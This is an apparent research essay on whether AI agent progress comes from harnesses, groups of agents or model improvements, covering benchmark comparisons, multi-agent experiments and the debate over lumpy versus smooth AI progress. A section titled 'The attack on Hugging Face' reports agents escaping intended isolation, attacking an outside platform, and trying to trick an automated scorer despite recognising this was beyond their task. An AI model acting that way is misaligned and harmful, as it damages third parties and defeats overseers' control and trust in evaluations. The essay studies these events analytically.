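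*HarnessX* (2026) reports similar evidence. It describes a system that automatically rewrites a harness based on an agent's failures. On a set of simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points, GPT-5.4 gained 20.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. Models that started with lower scores generally gained more.

Other evidence contradicts this trend. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models that had results in at least three harnesses on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. The typical model's best and worst scores were 13.6 points apart, and the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, was 20.8 points. Teams submitted these results themselves, so the scores may also reflect differences in settings and effort.

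In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test and published his predictions in advance. He compared five models in three harnesses: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a design in which copies of one model act as planner, worker and reviewer. He predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. On the harder tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied the most, from 56% in ReAct to 84% in the design with a reviewer, while GPT-5.5's varied by only about six points.

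The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts affected by a technical fault in Anthropic's service. If those count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, so the result does not show that the reviewer caused the improvement. But tools are part of the harness, so the test still shows that a strong model's performance can depend heavily on its harness.

Part of the disagreement comes from how hard the tasks are for each model. A better harness adds little when a model already solves almost every task, and it may not help much when the model solves almost none. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score varied by only six points across harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4, because it failed nearly every task, but by almost 11 on the easier TUA-Bench. A harness can help most when tasks are within a model's reach but not yet routine. As models improve, that range moves to harder tasks, so a harness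 can become unnecessary for today's work and still matter for the hardest tasks a model can attempt. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities therefore need to leave some margin for future harnesses.

So far, stronger models have also needed less planning from the harness, but memory, usable tools and clear feedback have remained important. Opus 4.5 could fix a bug with hardly any guidance on how to proceed, but every model still needs the harness to return error messages. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) suggests that stronger models may increasingly work out their own procedures for a task, but it also found that procedures written specifically for the ARC-AGI-3 games still helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's own reasoning between turns helped GPT-6 Astra even more on those games.

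### An old model in a new harness

We can't tell from these comparisons whether better harnesses could have made the agents of 2023 useful. To find out, researchers would have to run a 2023 model and a current model on the same tasks, each in both AutoGPT and a good harness from 2026. If the old model achieved most of the improvement in the new harness, integration was the main thing missing in 2023, but if the new model achieved most of it in AutoGPT, better models were responsible.

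Existing results cover one part of this design fairly well, the pairing of new models with a simple harness. mini-SWE-agent, whose loop is at least as simple as AutoGPT's, solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82.6% with GPT-5.5. New models can evidently do very well with a simple harness, at least at repairing bugs.

Much less is known about the opposite case. Ben Sghaier and colleagues come closest to testing it, but the releases they tested span only a few months. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness and retested key models. It changed the test environments and token limits at the same time, so the harness may not account for the whole increase.

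A good version of the experiment would use a model with downloadable weights, so that nobody could change or withdraw it, and new tasks that neither model had seen in training. Researchers would run every pairing several times and compare results at several fixed budgets. They would also have to adapt the new harness to the old model's short context, because the instructions and tool descriptions alone could otherwise fill most of it.

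Even then, the old model might fail because it had never practised with the new tools, so half of the test runs should use a copy of it given a small, fixed amount of training in the new harness. If the copy succeeded where the original failed, the original had mostly lacked practice. If both kept looping as AutoGPT did, the harness could not make up for what the model lacked.

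## Whether groups of agents can do what no member can

A harness can also run many agents at once and pass messages between them. The patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues holds that general ability could first appear in such a group, even if no member has it. Groups of agents often do better than single agents, but most of these results don't test the hypothesis. A group can gain by making more attempts, dividing the work among copies, or combining different skills, and only combining different skills lets it do something that no member could do with more time.

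### Attempts, copies and skills

Suppose a report requires a statistical analysis and a translation of Japanese sources, and is useless unless both are right. Agent A gets the analysis right 90% of the time and the translation 20% of the time. Agent B's rates are the reverse. Either agent alone succeeds 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2).

If agent A writes eight reports and a perfect checker picks out a good one, the chance of success rises to 80% (1 − 0.82^8). This assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of a model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their project the same name.

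Two copies of agent A could instead divide the report between them. They would finish sooner, and neither would have to fit the whole job into its context. But they would still succeed only 18% of the time, because the copy that translates is no better at Japanese than the original.

If agent A does the analysis and agent B the translation, they succeed 81% of the time. Agent A alone does about as well with eight attempts, so a high score is not enough to identify the source of a group's gain. But if agent A cannot translate at all, extra attempts and extra copies of it achieve nothing, while the mixed pair still succeeds 81% of the time. The patchwork hypothesis requires gains of this kind across a wide range of fields.

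*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) makes a similar distinction between running agents in parallel and giving them different roles. But assigning a role does not by itself add a skill, since an engineer can tell one copy to act as the translator without making it any better at translating.

Communication errors can cancel even a large gain from combining different skills. Agent B has to identify which passages matter for the analysis, and agent A has to interpret B's findings correctly. Suppose each exchange preserves the important details 80% of the time and one failure ruins the report. With one exchange, the pair succeeds 65% of the time (0.81 × 0.8). With four it succeeds 33% of the time, and with seven 17%, slightly less than either agent alone.

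### How large a group should be

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model this trade-off for firms that can employ people, AI systems or both. In their main example, coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which punishes weakness in either one. It is 1.8 for coders alone and 5 for an equal mix. Output then depends on the number of workers, m, and on how well they coordinate, c:

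output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When c is below 1, the last factor is the loss from coordinating. If c is 0.75, a coder working alone produces 3.6 units. In a firm of six coders, each produces 5.0, and in a firm of three coders and three writers, each produces 13.8. Dividing the work among people with the same skills adds 37% to output per person, and mixing skills nearly triples that higher output.

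A bigger firm is not always better, since two mixed firms of six workers produce 165.3 units in total and one firm of twelve produces 158.9. The best size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, which is 6 workers when c is 0.75, about 17 when it is 0.9 and about 57 when it is 0.97. When c is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. If something similar holds for AI agents, a modest improvement in coordination could make very large groups worthwhile.

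Imas and colleagues describe the formula as somewhat ad hoc, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. They think copies of an AI system could eventually coordinate better than people, because copies can hand over their complete working state and have no careers to protect. But in the model, copies of one AI system all have the same skills, so they gain nothing from mixing. The threefold gain requires workers whose skills differ as much as the coders' and writers' do. Today's leading AI models probably differ much less, since each can write both code and prose.

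### Comparisons with equal budgets

In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divides a question among several helpers running Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal test, this group scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. For example, the group could list the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by splitting the work among the helpers, whereas the single agent searched slowly and failed.

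The group also used far more tokens. Anthropic estimated that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and groups about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. That percentage can't be applied to the 90.2% gain, because the two figures come from different tests. But Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

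Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two effects. They compared single agents with groups on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and instructions. All members of a group ran the same model. Single agents received extra rounds of reasoning so that their maximum total matched the groups'. The groups had four designs. In one, the agents worked independently and the system joined their answers together. In another, a coordinator directed the agents. In a third, they debated one another, and the fourth combined a coordinator with debate.

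| Tasks | Single agent's score | Best group, relative change | Worst group, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Over all the tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news. But the Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved six blocks into place. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The group used much of its budget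 on messages.

Even the financial result is weak evidence for a patchwork, because the group consisted of copies. The members of the group that gained 57% did not communicate, so about 70% of the best group's gain did not require communication. The budgets were also less equal than they seem. Kim and colleagues matched rounds of reasoning, but report that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

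They also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the best group still did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and groups gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where it scored 34.4%. The statistical model behind the threshold explains 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and a simpler version without any measures of coordination explains 36%.

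Another apparent optimum comes from *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which reports that groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. But total token use kept rising as agents joined, so the result does not show that eight agents use fewer tokens than one to build an application.

### Can agents learn to cooperate?

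These groups might have done badly because their members were poor at working together, which better training could change. Anthropic tested this by giving four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, with some facts shared by all of them and others known to only one agent. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, and only the private ones revealed the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running the most capable model tested, Claude Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

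The Mythos 5 result shows that a group can reach an answer that no member's information would support on its own. The result is about combining different facts rather than different skills, and a person could get the same benefit by giving all the facts to one agent. But it suggests that the ability to combine knowledge depends heavily on the model.

A second experiment suggests the same. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Prescribing roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. The models differed in how they cooperated. Agents running older models edited the same files and produced conflicting changes, most of which never made it into the game. Agents running several newer models avoided such conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of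 their changes. In this experiment, using a better model improved cooperation more than organising the agents differently did.

Researchers at OpenAI have met a similar problem in training. One of them, Noam Brown, said in a September 2026 interview cited by Imas and colleagues that agents trained together easily settle into working independently. A plausible explanation is that agents gain nothing from reading messages until their partners write useful ones, and nothing from writing messages until their partners read them. In Brown's judgment, cooperation between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier, and the ability of single agents to work for a long time accounts for more.

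Epoch AI, in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, expects cooperation to become more important because, as tasks get longer, the time that parallel work saves becomes too valuable to ignore. Developers now often write the agents' roles by hand. If training takes over this job, it will be another case of absorption.

Copies may also start to differ as they work. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid virtual money for the chance to act and gradually develop specialised roles. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

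That comparison overstates the group's advantage, because about half of the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic judged the two methods roughly equal in tokens per flaw. Anthropic also calls the methods complementary because only 12 flaws were found by both. But those 12 were more than half of what the separate agents found, so the separate agents would have added only nine flaws to the group's total.

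### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest public example of cooperation between agents was unplanned. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. Within days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

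The agents seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, so that they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the others. An AI system assigned these overlapping categories, and the investigators did not check them in detail. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back for that reason.

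The agents had already found a way to cheat that would have worked. They believed OpenAI's scorer would detect it, but the scorer did not make the check they feared. Hundreds of agents shared this mistaken belief, and days of discussion did not correct it.

Much of what the group added came from having so many agents. If each of 700 independent agents had a 0.5% chance of making some crucial discovery, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them made it. Because the agents communicated, they could all then use each discovery. After one agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

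The agents also divided the work without an engineer assigning roles. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed projects involving hundreds of other agents. This let a project continue after the agent that started it stopped running. But agents also duplicated work and overwrote each other's changes, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal.

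Differences in skill between the agents probably contributed little, because about 95% of them ran the same model and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the more common model as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

Even so, the group could learn what happens after an answer is submitted, which no lone agent could do because an agent stops running when it submits. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of success to get this information for the others. A group of copies can therefore have an ability that its members lack, even if they all have the same skills. This matters for judging danger, but it falls well short of a patchwork AGI, because the agents were working in a single field in which their model was already strong.

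METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It cautions that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period METR studied, though many stopped abruptly on July 12 for unknown reasons, including the main coordinators of the attack.

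The public evidence also cannot show whether the cooperation arose by itself. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover the effect of that training. It also did not cover earlier episodes of unauthorised communication, which went back to May, or the later break-in at OpenAI.

The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

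To measure what communication added, researchers would have to compare one long-running agent, many isolated agents and many communicating agents, giving each setup the same tasks and total budget in a secure copy of the environment. Outsiders cannot estimate the budgets from the public report because OpenAI removed those figures. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

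## Whether AI advances come in a few large steps or many small ones

The abilities of a harness or a group of agents depend heavily on the models inside it, so forecasts of capable agents also depend on how models improve. *Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. If AI progress is lumpy, one laboratory could make a large advance and leave its competitors far behind, perhaps with little warning. If progress comes mostly from thousands of small improvements, competitors should stay close together, and each year's agents should resemble the previous year's.

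### An argument that began in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated how AI would advance in 2008 on a blog they shared. Hanson expected AI to develop as industry had, with many people adding inventions over decades. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from how much it knows, and that collecting so much knowledge takes a long time. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights mattered most. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to go from roughly human ability to unimaginable superintelligence in between a few hours and a few years.

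Nearly a decade later, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side because it improved extremely fast and surpassed earlier Go programs without using human games or anything else people had learned about Go. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending.

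Hanson answered with a test based on citations. Larger advances tend to attract more citations, and in most fields citations are distributed in nearly the same way once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 then counts the same as one with 200 in a field that averages 40. If a few large advances accounted for much more of the progress in machine learning than in other fields, its most important papers should be further above the average in citations than those elsewhere, but Hanson expected that they would not be.

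The test's great advantage is that anyone could run it long before AI became dangerous. But Hanson admitted that citations might depend on an advance's rank instead of its size. The biggest advance in every field would then get a similar share of the citations, even if it was enormous in one field and modest in another. He thought this unlikely. One of his readers raised a more serious problem. Many small improvements led to the first nuclear bomb, but the explosive yield stayed at zero until together they produced 22 kilotons. Citations might show that the research was gradual, but no one could have used them to predict the explosion.

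Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, later took up the case for smooth progress. His main reason was competition. If people can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and in a crowded field somebody will have done so. Companies look hard for anything that makes their products much better, so they should soon find any easy tenfold improvement.

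Yudkowsky's counterexample, which Byrnes also uses, was the sudden leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could have made them much better at both. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. Opening one would raise sales enormously overnight, but only because the managers had neglected sales for years.

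AI companies don't neglect usefulness in that way, so Christiano's reply is strong for abilities that customers want, but weaker for abilities nobody is trying to improve. Even in a competitive field, large gains can sometimes remain available. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once its harness used features OpenAI already had.

Readers who later scored the predictions in the 2008 debate disagreed about the winner, though some gave Hanson a small lead. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, but AI developers have largely abandoned that approach. Yudkowsky had expected clever algorithms to matter far more than computing power, but modern AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power. Language models can support either side. Their basic design is simple, as Yudkowsky expected, but they were not very useful until they were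 trained on much of what people have written, which is closer to Hanson's view.

### Jumps in other technologies

The debaters mostly argued from favourite examples. The research group AI Impacts tried to be more systematic by looking for *discontinuities*, advances that pushed some measure of progress far above its earlier trend. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a machine's speed had been rising by 2 miles per hour each year and a new design added 24 at once, that would be 12 years of progress. A jump in computer chess in 2007 represented a little over five years of progress.

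By this measure, jumps of more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare. AI Impacts had verified around five when it wrote that page, and knew of several other likely cases. Its larger survey, finished in 2020, counted ten events worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts are weak evidence of how often an ordinary technology has one.

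Whether an advance counts as a large jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were among the ten largest jumps because they released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but the survey found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

AI Impacts also sets aside measures that start at zero, because the first example of anything is an infinite improvement on none. This excludes many of Yudkowsky's best cases, such as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. The group argues that an important invention should also cause a jump in some broader measure that already existed. For example, an AI system with a new ability that could transform the economy should be much better than earlier systems at turning resources into profit. This is a good reply as long as somebody has been tracking the broader measure. Otherwise, a real jump could look like the uninteresting start of a new trend.

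### Taking a modern language model apart

For language models, researchers can measure the size of individual advances directly. According to an influential 2024 estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so a developer in 2023 would have needed only about 1/22,000 of the computing power (compute) to match a 2012 model. Averaged over the period, this looks like a steady stream of improvements that halved the necessary compute every eight months.

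Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which innovations produced the gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. This gives each innovation's compute-equivalent gain. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two.

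They also combined the changes, including the switch from the LSTM, the recurrent network that had been standard, to the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted total of 21.7, but the actual total at this small scale was only 7.9. The innovations therefore overlapped more than they helped one another, whereas supporters of integration expect the parts of an agent to strengthen one another.

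Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The second large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly six times a model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With 100 times the compute, a developer who followed this advice would make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and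 text should grow equally, which in this case means tenfold each. The two recipes nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested and differ more at larger sizes, so this gain also grows with scale.

At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
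| All the other changes they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. By this measure, two changes in eleven years account for 88% of the total gain, which makes AI research look as if it advances mostly in a few large steps.

However, the numbers for 2023 are extrapolations. The largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, and 2023 compute levels are over 100,000 times higher than those of the LSTM experiments, so a small error in how fast the advantage grows becomes a huge one. Epoch AI, using an earlier version of the paper and assuming a somewhat higher level of compute, got a total of more than 20,000. The estimate of 22,000 is also 6.5 times the paper's own total, and many small innovations could contribute to that gap. The conclusion that the transformer was by far the largest step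 is safer than the figure of 352.

### How one idea can look like steady progress

If one idea was responsible for most of the gain, it may seem strange that earlier researchers found a smooth trend. The reason is that the gain grows with compute, and developers have increased compute every year. Suppose the advantage of a new method over an old one is

gain = g × (C / C₀)^s

where C is the compute in use, g is the gain at a starting level C₀, and s sets how fast the gain grows. Let g be 10 and s be 0.3, so that the gain doubles each time compute grows tenfold. If developers use ten times more compute every two years and never change the method again, they get these results:

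| Year | Compute | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 80 | 1 |

Nobody has had a new idea since year 0, so progress measured against the new method is zero. A researcher who uses the old method as a baseline would still find that algorithms improve by 41% a year.

Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern with realistic numbers. They consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. These models improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so they show no improvement by that measure.

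A breakthrough can be hard to spot early if its advantage is small until it is used at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design is 1.1 times as efficient as its rival in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in one that is 100,000 times larger. A researcher with a small budget might reasonably discard it. Large companies can therefore get more from a published idea than small ones, and may be the only ones able to tell that it is important.

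Davidson also thinks AI companies mostly avoid the error in the table, because they probably compare each new training recipe with one from a few months earlier. Over such a short period, compute grows too little to inflate the result much. The error mainly affects estimates that span many years.

### What happened after the transformer

Most current forecasts concern progress since the transformer, and estimates of that progress conflict. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks that, apart from the correction of 2022, better learning algorithms have probably made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years.

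Byrnes suspects that such figures count some progress twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. It buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the share falls to 40%. Its engineers then find ways to get back to 60%. They might record a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but they have only restored the old efficiency on a larger system, and the company has already counted the extra chips as more compute. Byrnes notes that he has no experience training language models and that Amodei has a great deal, so this explanation is a guess.

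Byrnes also considers the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, which fell about 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in early 2026. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600 and did not measure them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the separate effects of better training data and better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by only 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while recent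 ones draw on the whole web and use trained filters to select useful pages. The two gains were mostly independent, so the best model recipe didn't need the best data to work.

Progress from better data is much less lumpy, because it comes from many separate efforts to collect and filter text. Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones. They also think the factor of 3.7 understates the value of research on model design, which mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from failing. A change that allows a run ten times larger may not improve efficiency at the old size.

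Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for large steps in a different way. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a statistical model to divide the differences between scores into the effects of compute, techniques that spread to all developers, each company's own methods, and factors specific to individual models.

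For the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Over the period, shared techniques became 7.5 times more efficient, while the compute used for the best models grew about 5,000 times. Because scores rise with the logarithm of compute, the growth in compute contributed about four times as much to scores as the improvement in shared techniques.

This seems to favour general training over both integration and new ideas, but if an idea such as the transformer becomes more valuable as compute grows, the statistical model counts the added value as an effect of compute. The data also end before most of the growth in reasoning models. The study does show that no company had a secret that could put it far ahead at the frontier without a great deal of compute. Among smaller models, however, two from the same company, released at about the same time, could easily differ 40-fold in how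 efficiently they used compute.

Byrnes draws a more worrying lesson from the slow progress after 2018. He thinks it suggests that researchers with a new method quickly get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. If a different kind of AI replaced language models, its developers might then need little time to make it efficient, as he argued in *Foom & Doom 1*. He considers the evidence for this weak. The work on keeping large training runs stable also gives a reason to doubt his conclusion, since reaching today's scale took years of effort that is largely left out of an efficiency measure.

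### Reasoning models as a candidate breakthrough

Reasoning models, the best recent candidate for a breakthrough, fall outside most of these measurements. OpenAI introduced them with o1 in 2024, and they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program only has to compare the final answer with the correct one. Training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely, as it did with Composer 2's actions.

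The reasoning model integrated components that already existed. Reinforcement learning is decades old, researchers had been prompting language models to reason step by step since about 2022, and problems with known answers were plentiful. But the model's results look more like a breakthrough. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet had capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

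The method may not have worked until ordinary training produced good enough models. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem, with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt, it will solve fewer than 1% of the problems and learn nothing from the rest. With a 10% chance, it will solve about 57% of them. Each success also makes later successes more likely, so learning speeds up. Gradual progress in ordinary training could therefore make an old method start to work rather suddenly.

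Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, although reasoning models also cost much more to run. That would make it a larger step than Chinchilla and a smaller one than the transformer. The comparison is loose because the transformer estimate is based on how well models predict text, while the reasoning estimate is based on what they can do.

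Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the same step in the trend of AI progress. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures, then checks which best predicts the later part. On three measures, including METR's time horizon, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

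In the long run, the faster trend matters more than the one-time jump because its effect grows every year. But Epoch AI warns that several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well. The three measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. Reinforcement learning may have caused a sudden advance in work that programs can check and a much smaller one elsewhere.

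The step also reached different companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that both may have had the same gain from reasoning, with Anthropic's arriving later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research. If nostalgebraist is right, a single large advance gave one company a lead for about a year before a competitor overtook it. That would be a larger step than Hanson expected, but far from the runaway lead that Yudkowsky feared.

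### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record that allows a different test. *Pretraining* is a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict text, and *perplexity* measures how well it does so. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

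Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is the key to understanding progress in AI. Developers use a variety of methods, Pachocki writes, but these mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. This is close to the general-training view, with integration in a supporting role.

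OpenAI measured 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The drop in the nine months to November would have taken more than five years at the old rate. This is a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard, though it amounts to less than ten years of progress at the old rate, and it was spread over several models instead of one.

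*gw's Shortform* suggests that a sudden advance at OpenAI may have come from gradual research, rather than from AI systems starting to speed up AI research, which is the obvious worry. OpenAI had failed to make its pretraining runs larger for about two years. In about March 2026 it had a new model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Over those two years, the company had also gained computing power that its pretraining runs had not yet used. The explanation fits the timing well, but gw doesn't claim to have proved it.

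The slow period before 2026 supports this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining despite being nearly three years apart, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. He also reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, because the sample of code was small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period.

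Broader measures of ability did not speed up in the same way. The Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output. They suggested this could explain why loss broke its trend but two capability indexes did not.

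Loss also misses a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much this matters for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, newer models were more capable, and capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall. This suggests that pretraining and everything after it have recently contributed about equally, though the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' models.

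### Sudden ideas, abilities and effects

Many of these disagreements shrink when sudden ideas are distinguished from sudden gains in measured ability and sudden effects on the world. The transformer was a sudden idea, but its advantage over older networks grew for years as developers added compute. Most people noticed it only in late 2022, when ChatGPT brought a language model to millions of users within weeks. AlphaGo Zero was a sudden improvement in ability that changed little outside board games. If gw is right, OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 showed a sudden measured improvement even though the ideas behind it came gradually.

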